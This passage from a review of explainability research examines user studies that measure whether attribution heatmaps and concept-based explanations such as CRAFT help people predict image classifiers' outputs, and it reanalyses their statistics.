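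Utility also has a maximum, which depends on how accurate people are without maps. They averaged 61.6% on the huskies, so perfect predictions would give a Utility of about 1.6. On the leaves, where they averaged 75.2%, the maximum is 1.33, so no method could have matched Grad-CAM's score on the huskies. Low scores can mislead too, since a person who guessed at random on every husky would still score about 0.8. Utility can therefore rank methods within one scenario, but comparing scenarios requires the accuracies themselves.

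A low Utility score has at least two possible causes, because an explanation can contain too much for anyone to grasp or simplify so far that it misleads. Colin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and they wanted one number that penalises both faults. Utility does, because unreadable and unfaithful maps both lead to bad predictions, but a researcher can't tell from the score which fault to fix.

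### Testing the same people before and after

The closest earlier design is Hase and Bansal's, which used text and tabular data. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested 32 undergraduates in person. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, a requirement set because some of the explanations involved probabilities. Ten students came back for a second test with different data and a different method, and the results include 39 tests.

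Their forward test had four phases:

1. The student studied 16 examples with true labels and model outputs.
2. The student predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The experiment measured the usefulness of the explanations by the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, the student saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, the student also saw an explanation of the original output. With the husky, for example, the student would see the snow map and predict the classifier's answer if the snow were replaced with grass.

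Hase and Bansal also balanced their data so that naming the true label would not help. Correct and incorrect outputs appeared equally often for each class, and an edited input had an even chance of keeping its original output. They made sure the students knew this.

The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five features with a numerical weight for each, which makes it the most similar to a heatmap. Anchor gave a rule, for example that the presence of a certain word nearly guarantees a positive output. A third method edited the input step by step until the output flipped, and a fourth compared the input to a similar known case, called a prototype. The fifth combined the other four.

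Most of the explanations made no clear difference. With tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Prototypes raised it by almost 10 points in the counterfactual test, with a similar margin. The other results were compatible with no effect, as was the overall result for the text data. Hase and Bansal split their responses once by type of data and once by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5%, about one of those would look significant even if none of the explanations worked, so the two positive results are encouraging but tentative.

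One of their examples suggests why explanations fail. Anchor explained the model's positive rating of a review with the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and had two other changes, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help the students answer the question. Across all methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

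The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 5.2. The ratings could still be modestly linked to accuracy, but this result doesn't support using them in place of a test.

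Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. Colin and colleagues rightly object that everyone saw the same items first without explanations and then with them. By the second round, the students had spent more time with the examples and had already thought about each test item once. The experiment had no group that went through both rounds without explanations, which would have shown how much this helped. It probably made the explanations look more useful than they are, which weakens the two positive results but not the many null results. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect by lowering scores in the second round.

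The before-and-after design has the advantage of comparing each student with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Comparing separate groups requires more people because those differences remain. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per condition, whereas Hase and Bansal had about four tests for each pairing of a method with a type of data. Hase and Bansal's students also complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to use it, so Colin and colleagues let participants in the 2022 experiment look back at the training images.

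Researchers still use both kinds of test that Hase and Bansal ran, now mostly for explanations in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses their two-phase setup to test language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual test on similar material. A language model is cheaper than a human participant, but using one to test heatmaps would leave out part of what Utility measures, which is whether a person can make sense of the picture.

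### Two classes and a few minutes

Colin and colleagues used only two classes per scenario because they thought more would overload participants. They add that any larger problem can be turned into a choice between one class and everything else. This is true, but it changes the task. A person can predict whether a classifier will output "husky" or "wolf" from a single feature that separates the two, such as the snow. If the classifier has a thousand classes, predicting when it will output "wolf" also requires knowing what makes it output "coyote" or "sled", and a map for "wolf" may show little about either.

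The participants were lay people. This hardly matters for the husky images, since noticing snow takes no training. With the leaf images, a botanist might recognise a known feature in what a lay person sees only as a bright patch, so the results could understate how useful a map is to an expert. They could also overstate it, if the botanist would have spotted the feature without the map.

Fifteen training images are also very few. A developer who looks through several hundred outputs might notice the snow without any map, and then Grad-CAM would only save time. A subtler pattern might become visible only after several hundred maps, so the method would appear useless in an experiment of five to eight minutes.

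## Results for the husky, leaf and fox classifiers

In the 2022 experiment, how much a map helped people depended heavily on the classifier. Grad-CAM had the highest Utility of the six methods for the husky classifier and the lowest for the fox classifier. The table gives each method's Utility and, in brackets, its average lead in percentage points over the group without maps. Colin and colleagues found the scores in bold to be significantly better than having no map.

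| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** (+20.9) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.90 (−6.3) |
| Occlusion | **1.22** (+13.3) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.92 (−4.5) |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** (+12.4) | **1.13** (+9.8) | 0.93 (−4.4) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 (+9.5) | **1.11** (+8.3) | 0.98 (−1.3) |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 (+4.0) | **1.13** (+9.6) | 1.00 (+0.1) |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 (+4.1) | 1.05 (+4.5) | 0.95 (−3.2) |
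| Control map | 0.95 (−3.0) | 1.02 (+1.6) | 0.94 (−3.8) |

The group without maps correctly predicted 61.6% of the outputs for the huskies, 75.2% for the leaves and 59.9% for the foxes.

### Huskies and wolves

Colin and colleagues used InceptionV1, the convolutional network from the original wolf experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, and biased it with a similar set of photographs. Participants had to discover that the network relied on the background.

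An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group, showed a clear effect of the condition (p < 0.001). Colin and colleagues then compared each method with the baseline using Tukey's test, which is stricter because it corrects for the number of comparisons. Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) all differed significantly from the baseline.

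If heatmaps help people at all, they should help in this scenario, because the experimenters planted the bias, it depends on a single cue, and anyone who notices the cue can name it. Colin and colleagues used the scenario partly to check their protocol, since Ribeiro and colleagues had already found that explanations help people notice this kind of bias.

People given Grad-CAM's maps also spent less time, averaging 169 seconds, compared with averages of 208 to 221 seconds for the other five methods.

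Plain gradient maps became more helpful over the sessions, which their small average benefit in the table doesn't show. In the first session, people who saw these maps scored slightly below the baseline, at 53.9% against 55.7%. By the third, they were about ten points above it, at 73.3% against 62.9%. Perhaps people need more examples before they can recognize a snowy background in a scatter of bright specks. A longer experiment might have narrowed the gap between plain gradient and Grad-CAM.

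### Leaves

The leaf classifier sorts photographs into two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and theirs). Colin and colleagues describe this as a real-world problem for palaeobotanists. They picked two families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to find a subtler cue. The classifier seems to rely on the leaf's veins or margin. The paper doesn't name the network.

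Here plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) beat the baseline. The gains are modest, partly because people did well without any map, reaching 78.6% in the third session.

Participants may have learned as much about leaves as about the classifier. Colin and colleagues did not balance correct and incorrect outputs in this scenario. If the classifier was usually right, its outputs served as correct labels, and participants who learned to tell the two families apart would have predicted those outputs well. The result is still useful for a botanist who wants to learn from the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the maps would help somebody find the classifier's errors.

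### Kit foxes and red foxes

The third classifier was a ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues chose kit fox and red fox as the two classes because the network confused them often enough for half of the outputs shown to be wrong. Participants had to work out what made the network call one fox a kit fox and another a red fox. Nobody had planted a bias, so there was no known answer.

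No method helped. The analysis of variance found no significant difference among the eight groups, and the best method, plain gradient, scored a tenth of a point above the baseline. People without maps scored 60%. They would have scored 50% by naming the animal correctly every time, so they probably learned something from the outputs alone.

In groups of this size, accuracy can evidently change by about 12 points between sessions by chance. Accuracy with the control map fell from 60.7% to 48.5%, and learning can't explain this because the map contains no information about the classifier. Over the same sessions, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 62.6% with Gradient times Input and from 50.3% to 61.4% with SmoothGrad. These changes are about as large, so they may also be chance rather than late learning.

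The choice of foxes also limits how far the result applies to other errors. Colin and colleagues chose the two foxes because the network confuses them so often, and they suspect that the animals look too similar in the places the maps highlight. A heatmap might make it much easier to understand a network that mistakes a bus for a tram because of the rails.

### Coarse maps for coarse cues

Plain gradient had the joint lowest score of the six methods on the huskies and the joint highest on the leaves. Colin and colleagues explain this by the size of the cue. Plain gradient's noisy maps break a large cue, such as a snowy background, into many small patches, so a viewer can't tell whether the classifier relies on the whole background or on some complicated combination of details. The smoother maps of SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Occlusion largely avoid this problem.

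On a leaf, the cue may be a vein a few pixels wide. Plain gradient maps look less noisy on leaves, so SmoothGrad has little noise to remove. Grad-CAM and Occlusion highlight both the vein and the area around it, and Colin and colleagues think this made participants take longer to find the cue.

The husky results support this account well, since Grad-CAM led plain gradient by 17 points, far more than chance would produce. The support from the leaf results is much weaker. Plain gradient led Grad-CAM by about two points, and the two groups were already close in the first session, at 83.2% and 81.9%. The occlusion group fits the idea of slower learning, rising from 78.8% in the first session to 86.1% in the second, but the Grad-CAM group barely changed.

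Gradient times Input had the lowest score of the six methods on the leaves, even though it gives every pixel its own value and its maps should have suited them. Fine resolution is therefore not enough on its own. The method may have done poorly because its maps copy edges in the image, a problem Smilkov and colleagues had warned about, and a leaf has many veins that the classifier might not use.

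Colin and colleagues proposed this hypothesis after seeing the results. The two scenarios also differ in ways other than the size of the cue, such as how well people did without maps and how familiar the objects were. A direct test would keep the photographs the same, train one classifier to rely on the background and another on a small mark, and show people maps of both at several degrees of blur. If the hypothesis is right, the best degree of blur should differ between the two classifiers.

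There is some independent evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the images. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), people classified image segments. Segments from Grad-CAM were easy to interpret for landscapes and indoor scenes but not for objects, and the reverse was true for XRAI, another attribution method.

### In what sense SmoothGrad is the most useful

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the methods they tested because it is the only one that beat the baseline significantly in both scenarios where maps helped at all. Grad-CAM has a higher average over the husky and leaf scenarios together, 1.22 compared with 1.17 for SmoothGrad, and it remains ahead if the foxes are included.

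That distinction depends on a difference of less than one percentage point. The paper doesn't give the spread of individual scores, but it can be estimated from the published averages and F values. An F value is the variance between group averages, multiplied by the number of people per group and divided by the variance among people within a group. For the leaves, this gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points within a group. With eight groups of 30, Tukey's test then requires a lead of about 7.7 points, which Integrated Gradients passed with 8.3 and Grad-CAM and Occlusion missed with 7.4 each.

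If two or three more people in the Grad-CAM group had found the cue, Grad-CAM's results would probably have been significant in both scenarios, like SmoothGrad's, and with a higher average. So the result doesn't give developers much reason to prefer SmoothGrad in general. On this evidence, Grad-CAM is the better choice for a suspected bias in the background. For fine detail, several methods did about equally well, but people were fastest with Grad-CAM, taking 155 seconds compared with 269 for SmoothGrad.

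### What the fox result can exclude

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the maps don't help or that the experiment was too small to detect the help they give. The number of answers sets a limit on its precision. Thirty people with 21 test images each give 630 answers, so at an accuracy of 60% the standard error for one group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{630}} \approx 0.0195$$

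or about 2 percentage points. For a difference between two groups, it is 2.8 points, and the 95% margin is about 5.4 points in either direction.

This calculation treats all 630 answers as independent, as though everybody had the same ability. The F value can be used to check how much this assumption affects the margin. The variance of the eight fox averages is about 5.3, so the variance among people in the same group is roughly 30 × 5.3 / 1.26 ≈ 126, a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The margin for a difference becomes 5.7 points, barely wider than before.

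On the huskies, the same method gives a standard deviation of about 14 points, while chance alone would produce only about 10 on 21 questions. One would expect this extra spread if some people noticed the snow and others didn't. On the foxes, people's scores varied hardly more than they would by chance, which is consistent with almost nobody finding a reliable rule.

The experiment therefore rules out anything like Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on the huskies, but not a small benefit. Plain gradient's true gain on the foxes could plausibly be nearly 6 points, which would be a Utility of about 1.10, the same as Grad-CAM and Occlusion scored on the leaves. Tukey's test would have required a lead of about 9 points for significance, and a method with a true gain of 5 points would have reached that only about one time in ten.

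Fel, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, states the outcome more bluntly in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). The thesis describes attribution methods as "of little use in understanding the models", sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. The fox results support the claim about complex settings. The leaf results fit it less well, because three methods helped even though the leaves were unfamiliar to lay people and the cue was subtle.

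### The printed effect sizes

Colin and colleagues also report η², the share of the variation in scores that goes with the condition. They give 0.089 for the huskies, which they call a medium effect, and 0.042 for the leaves, which they call small. These numbers don't match their F values. In an ordinary analysis with one score per person,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{7F}{7F + d}$$

where 7 is the number of conditions minus one and *d* is the number of people minus the number of conditions. For the huskies, F = 9.19 and *d* = 234, so η² is 0.22. For the leaves, F = 4.29 and *d* = 232, which gives 0.11.

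The most likely explanation is that the published values count each person's three sessions as separate observations. That would add the variation between sessions to the total, so the condition would account for a smaller share of it. The formula then gives about 0.084 and 0.041, close to the published values. Colin and colleagues don't state which model they fitted, either in the paper or on the page for their software package, so this is a guess. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracies or the p-values. For comparison with experiments that use one score per person, the appropriate values are 0.22 and 0.11, which are conventionally considered a large and a medium effect.

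### Later uses of the protocol

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tested concept-based explanations on the same three scenarios. Their own method, CRAFT, reached a Utility of 1.53 on the huskies and 1.15 on the leaves, both higher than any attribution method. On the foxes, it scored 0.87 and an older concept-based method, ACE, scored 0.78, so concept-based methods failed there as heatmaps had. Fel and colleagues reprinted the existing accuracies for the six attribution methods, so the agreement between the two papers on those numbers is not a replication.

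In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the protocol with 465 people. They kept the huskies and foxes, replaced the leaves with otters and beavers, and compared their own concept-based method with ACE and CRAFT. They tested no attribution maps, but their results are still relevant to the 2022 scores because they recruited new groups that saw either no maps or control maps.

Their husky results show how much Utility depends on the baseline group. People given ACE explanations averaged 68.7%, close to the 71.0% that Fel and colleagues found. But ACE's Utility fell from 1.15 to 1.01, mainly because the new group without explanations averaged 68.2% instead of 61.6%. With that baseline, Grad-CAM's 2022 accuracy would give a Utility of 1.21 instead of 1.34, and SmoothGrad's 1.09 instead of 1.20. The photographs or the classifier may have differed, so the 2022 baseline wasn't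 necessarily too low. But each scenario compares all six methods with a single group of about 30 people, so an unrepresentative group would shift all six scores together.

The baseline changed even more for the foxes. People without explanations averaged 86% in the new experiment and 60% in the old one, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the new classifier was right about most of the photographs, people could have predicted its answers by naming the fox. At a baseline of 86%, the highest possible Utility is about 1.17, so Utility scores from the two fox tests are not comparable, even though the classes have the same names.

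The new control groups also provide evidence about the claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which the 2022 experiment supported only weakly. Geng and colleagues got control scores of 0.92 for the huskies, 1.00 for the otters and beavers, and 0.93 for the foxes. The 2022 scores of 0.95 and 0.94 were for the same two pairs of animals that scored below 1 here, so some harm on those pairs is more believable. The leaves, otters and beavers show no sign of it, so an uninformative map does harm only on certain tasks, if at all.

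### Other comparisons of methods

Later studies have also compared attribution methods by their usefulness to people. *A Human-Centric Assessment of the Usefulness of Attribution Methods in Computer Vision*, by Rim, Shaker and colleagues (2024), appeared at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in an experiment with 166 people, again with separate groups for the methods. They measured what users could do, collected users' opinions, and computed scores that don't involve people. Their experiment shares only Grad-CAM with the 2022 one, so it can't confirm or overturn the order of the other five methods.

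*MorphoSHAP* (2026) also includes Grad-CAM, along with three methods related to SHAP, which divides the score among parts of the image. Each of 43 participants saw 20 heatmaps, five from each method, next to a masked version of the photograph, and had to identify the object. The masks left the same area visible for all four methods, so none had the advantage of showing more of the picture.

However, naming the object is an image-focused task, so success at it is poor evidence that a map would help people predict a classifier's outputs.

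## Why knowing where a model looks may not be enough

None of the six attribution methods helped people predict the fox classifier's outputs. Colin and colleagues think this is because an attribution map shows which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. Suppose the classifier distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes by their ears. A good map is bright over the ears of both animals, but the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to pointed ears, round ears or ears with a broad base, so she can't predict its output for a new fox.

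Location is enough in the husky example, because a viewer who sees that the map highlights the ground can also see snow in one photograph and grass in another. The extra information matters when the two classes look alike in the highlighted areas.

Fel and colleagues describe a ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap of the important pixels does not explain this error. Their concept-based method, CRAFT, traced it mainly to the concepts of dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow off a driveway.

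In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel proposes a rival hypothesis, that explanations may fail because the classifier doesn't reason as people do. If the fox classifier responds to a texture that people barely notice, describing the texture may help them no more than a heatmap does. Fel tested a remedy by training networks to imitate human explanations as well as classify images. The networks adopted strategies more like people's and became more accurate.

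### Are the maps too complicated?

A simpler possibility is that people couldn't read the fox maps. To check this, Colin and colleagues needed to measure how complicated a heatmap is. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the picture. A plain white square needs a very short program, while random static needs one about as long as a list of its pixels.

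No general procedure can compute this length, so Colin and colleagues approximated it with JPEG, a common format for compressing photographs. The more a heatmap shrinks under compression, the simpler it is. They computed this approximation for each method in each scenario and compared it with Utility.

The simplest maps were the most useful on the huskies, and the result on the leaves was inconclusive. None of the maps were useful on the foxes, but they were not noticeably more complex than the others. So complexity doesn't explain the failure, although Colin and colleagues warn that compressed size may not match what people find visually complex.

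The husky correlation may add little to what the accuracies already showed. JPEG compresses smooth blobs into smaller files than scattered specks, so Grad-CAM's maps, which are enlarged from a coarse grid, were almost certain to count as simple. They may have worked well because a blob is a good way to mark a snowy background, and not because simple maps are better in general.

### Do the highlighted patches look alike?

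To test their own hypothesis, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the two classes look in the highlighted places. For each method, they cut out the patches of the photographs that its maps rank as most important, then compared patches from one class with patches from the other.

They made the comparison with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. LPIPS feeds two patches through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, using weights fitted to people's judgments of which images look alike. The distance is 0 for identical patches. Colin and colleagues subtracted it from 1, so a higher score means that the patches look more alike:

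$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(p_1, p_2)$$

Here *p*₁ is a patch from one class and *p*₂ is a patch from the other. The table gives the scores. Scores in bold are for maps that were significantly better than no map.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **0.241** | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | **0.282** | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | **0.285** | **0.286** | 0.384 |
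| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | **0.411** | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | **0.334** | 0.378 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

Colin and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between how similar the patches are and how useful the maps are. In the published numbers for all 18 combinations of method and scenario, the correlation between similarity and Utility is about −0.75.

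Within the husky scenario, the correlation is even stronger, at about −0.97, but the reason may have little to do with the hypothesis. Grad-CAM's patches probably look so different because its maps highlight the background, and snow doesn't look like grass. Plain gradient also highlights specks on the animals, and a husky's fur looks much like a wolf's. The similarity score therefore partly measures how well a map locates the cue, that is, how well it shows where the classifier looks.

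On the leaves, the correlation between similarity and Utility is about −0.62, but it is almost exactly zero without Gradient times Input, which had both the highest similarity and the lowest Utility. On the foxes, the differences in Utility between methods are no larger than chance would produce, so a correlation there would mean little.

The high fox scores also have two possible explanations. The patches may look alike because the classifier relies on a subtle difference at those places, or because the maps missed the real cue and highlighted something that both foxes share. Colin and colleagues saw no pattern in their computed faithfulness scores that could explain the fox result, but this counts against the second explanation only to the extent that those scores are reliable.

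### A threshold that one method breaks

Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may stop being useful beyond a certain similarity, however faithful or simple they are. The natural candidate for this threshold is the lowest fox score, 0.378. Two leaf scores are above it. Gradient times Input scored 0.440 and gave no significant benefit, which fits this threshold, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 and its maps significantly helped people. Raising the threshold above 0.411 doesn't solve the problem, because it would then be higher than all six fox scores.

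Perhaps people can sometimes work out the missing information for themselves. A map that highlights the veins of a leaf doesn't show which feature of the veins the classifier uses, but someone who compares the veins of several leaves might notice it.

The threshold fits the results better as a rough tendency. Maps gave a significant benefit in five of the ten combinations below 0.378 and in only one of the eight at or above it. But six of those eight come from the fox task, which also differs from the other two tasks in other ways. It had no planted bias, unlike the husky task, and half of the outputs shown were wrong by design, unlike in the leaf task.

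Each scenario has only one pair of classes, so all of these differences vary with similarity. More than three quarters of the covariance between similarity and Utility comes from differences between the three scenario averages, so the evidence for the hypothesis is effectively closer to three data points than to 18.

A better test would use one network and many pairs of ImageNet classes, from nearly identical animals to ones nobody would confuse, with the same share of errors in each pair. Colin and colleagues estimate $50 per group, so testing twenty pairs with and without Grad-CAM would cost about $2,000. A more direct test would train one classifier to respond to the shape of a fox's ears and another to respond to their colour. The two classifiers' maps would look nearly the same. If the hypothesis is right, the maps should do little to help people tell the classifiers apart, but a description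 of the feature should help a lot.

### CRAFT: adding the missing information

If people fail because they lack information about the feature, an explanation that supplies that information should help. CRAFT is designed to do this without anyone having to name the features in advance.

To explain a class such as "wolf", a program collects the images that the classifier labels "wolf", whether or not the label is correct. It cuts random crops from them, enlarges the crops and records the network's activations for each one at an intermediate layer. The activations form a table *A* with one row per crop. The program then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, using only numbers that are zero or positive:

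$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| A - U W^{\top} \big\|_F^2$$

The double bars stand for the overall size of the error. Each column of *W* is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across crops. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. A crop might contain 0.8 of one concept and 0.1 of another. To interpret a concept, people look at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops all show snow, they can conclude that the concept is snow.

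When the crops have no obvious theme, the program can take the 10% in which the concept is strongest and repeat the procedure at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several features into one.

A concept that makes sense to people might still be irrelevant to the classifier, so CRAFT also measures importance. It multiplies each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, like turning a dimmer switch, and records how the class score *Y* changes. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

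$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*M*ᵢ is the dimmer for concept *i*, and *M*₋ᵢ, written with a tilde in the formula, stands for all the others. The numerator is the variance in the score when only this dimmer changes, averaged over many settings of the others. If the score were 3 × snow + 1 × fur, snow would have an index of 0.9 and fur 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. Finally, CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept to show where it appears in a photograph.

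Fel and colleagues tested the full method and a version that showed the concepts without heatmaps. The average accuracies over the three sessions, with the 2022 results for comparison, make it possible to separate the two kinds of information:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM (location only) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
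| CRAFT concepts without heatmaps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts with heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

In the husky scenario, people who saw concepts did about as well as people who saw locations, and those who saw both did about ten points better than either group. This is good evidence that the two kinds of information complement each other. It is less clear why concepts helped when the location already seemed to reveal the answer. Perhaps seeing several crops of snow side by side removes any doubt about which part of the background matters.

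On the leaves, full CRAFT was only about one point ahead of SmoothGrad, which is well within chance.

The hypothesis was meant to explain the case of the foxes, but CRAFT showed no sign of helping there. It is uncertain how far the CRAFT group fell short of the group without explanations, because the latter came from the 2022 experiment.

The hypothesis could still be true despite this result if CRAFT failed to convey what the classifier responds to. It shows each concept as a set of crops, and viewers have to work out what the crops have in common. If it found an "ear" concept for each fox, the two sets of ears might look as similar as the patches the heatmaps highlighted. The result also fits Fel's rival hypothesis, that the classifier relies on something people don't readily see.

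People often can't tell what a set of crops has in common. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people five crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The experts were right 70.2% of the time and the lay people 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. With finer concepts from an earlier layer, the figures rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, although only the lay people's improvement was significant.

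### Concepts that people have to interpret

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) got a less encouraging result for concept-based explanations in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated artificial images, so they knew which attributes biased the classifier, and measured how well people identified those attributes. Their dataset, Two4Two, suits tests of explanations that go beyond location because it includes features that overlap in space, which a heatmap can't separate.

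One user study tested automatically discovered concepts and counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would change the classifier's output. Neither did significantly better than a simple baseline that used only the classifier's outputs. Participants' scores with the baseline left room for improvement, so a ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain the result. Participants had trouble interpreting the concepts and couldn't identify the relevant attributes.

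This result conflicts less than it seems to with CRAFT's success on the huskies, because a snowy background is easy to recognise in a row of crops, while an abstract attribute of an artificial object may not be. Both experiments suggest that discovering a concept inside a network is useful only if people can recognise it.

One way around this is to choose the concepts beforehand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have defined and then computes its answer from those predictions. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, trained one to predict 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", from photographs of skin. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The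 model was right on seven of the ten.

All the doctors saw the model's diagnosis and its concepts, and they could move a slider to change a concept and watch the diagnosis update. The group that also saw attribution maps was right 81.7% of the time, and the group without maps was right 75% of the time. A one-tailed test, which considers only the possibility that maps help, gave p = 0.09, and a two-tailed test would roughly double that. Each group had six doctors, and the difference between the groups was four correct diagnoses out of 60 per group. The result is compatible with a useful gain from maps and with no gain. The experiment also can't show whether the concepts helped, because every doctor had them.

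The doctors with maps moved the sliders 11 times, compared with 82 times in the other group. Furby and colleagues think the maps gave doctors enough insight that they had less need to experiment with the sliders. That is plausible, but in groups of six, one or two keen users could produce such a difference.

Their second experiment did include people who saw no explanations. A model advised 104 people, mostly university staff and students, on the best move in Blackjack. With an accurate model, people who saw only its advice chose the right move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for people who also saw its concepts, such as the total value of their cards. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the advantage of seeing concepts was just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042).

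Adding sliders and maps to the concepts gave mixed results. With the accurate model, accuracy was about 83%, slightly worse than with no explanation. It was between 83% and 87% with the less accurate model, which was better than with no explanation. The card total is also an unusually convenient concept, because it gives a player most of what they need to choose a move. The experiment therefore supports explanations based on concepts people already use in the task, but doesn't show that concepts in general are better than maps.

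### More informative maps

A single heatmap also gives an incomplete account of where a model looks, because it can't show that either of two regions alone would be enough for the model's answer. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and searched for small sets of squares that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. For 80% of ImageNet's validation images, ten squares or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough.

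Many images had more than one such set. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per image when the sets can't overlap, and about five when they can share one square. These averages are hard to reconcile with their breakdown of the results. Even the most thorough search found only one non-overlapping set for 79% of the images, so alternative explanations may be less common than the averages suggest.

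They display the alternatives as a graph. The top shows up to three sufficient regions, and below each one the graph shows versions with one square removed, along with the classifier's confidence in each. On a photograph of a goldfinch, for example, a viewer can see which squares the classifier doesn't need and which ones sharply lower its confidence when removed.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, divided into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two copies that had different parts covered. The task was to predict which copy would leave the classifier more confident of its original answer. Students with the graph got 8.6 of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with I-GOS, another heatmap method. Guessing would get 5 right on average.

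The gap is large, but the test favoured the graph. The explanation stayed on the screen while students answered, and clicking on an option highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Since the graph lists the classifier's confidence for partly covered versions of the same photograph, students could do much of the task by looking up a similar case. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without the clicking or without the lower levels of the graph. Even without clicking, the graph still led to higher scores than either heatmap.

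Students with the heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, whereas students with the graph were less confident when they were wrong. They also took longer. None of this required information about what the classifier detects in a region, so better information about location can be useful by itself. The experiment didn't test whether it would help people predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

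For lookalike classes, a map can also answer a more specific question. A contrastive map marks the pixels that favour one class over another, such as "kit fox" over "red fox", so it should leave out features that the two share. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes a score for such maps:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_{\alpha}\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

*A* is the class the classifier predicts, and *B* is its highest-scoring rival from the same group of classes, such as another kind of dog. The program blacks out the share α of pixels that, according to the map, most favour *B* over *A*, which gives the image *x*_α. It increases α from 10% to 90% in 10-point steps, plots the lead of *A* over *B* against α, and takes the area under the curve as the summary score. If the map correctly marks the evidence for *B*, *A* should be well ahead once those pixels are hidden.

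On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the contrastive versions of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients scored 22.6 and 13.5. The best method, at 25.1, was Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop it. The paper also reports much higher scores for explaining how two broad groups differ, such as cars and trucks, than for explaining how one class differs from the rest of its group. It attributes this to the features that closely related classes share. That would fit the fox result, but the two scores average over different sets of classes, so they aren't directly comparable.

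The paper tested these maps only with computed scores, not with people. A contrastive map might help someone who had been looking at the fox's tail when the difference was in the ears. She would still have to work out what about the ears makes the classifier label the image "kit fox".

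## Finding a model's faults and guessing its errors
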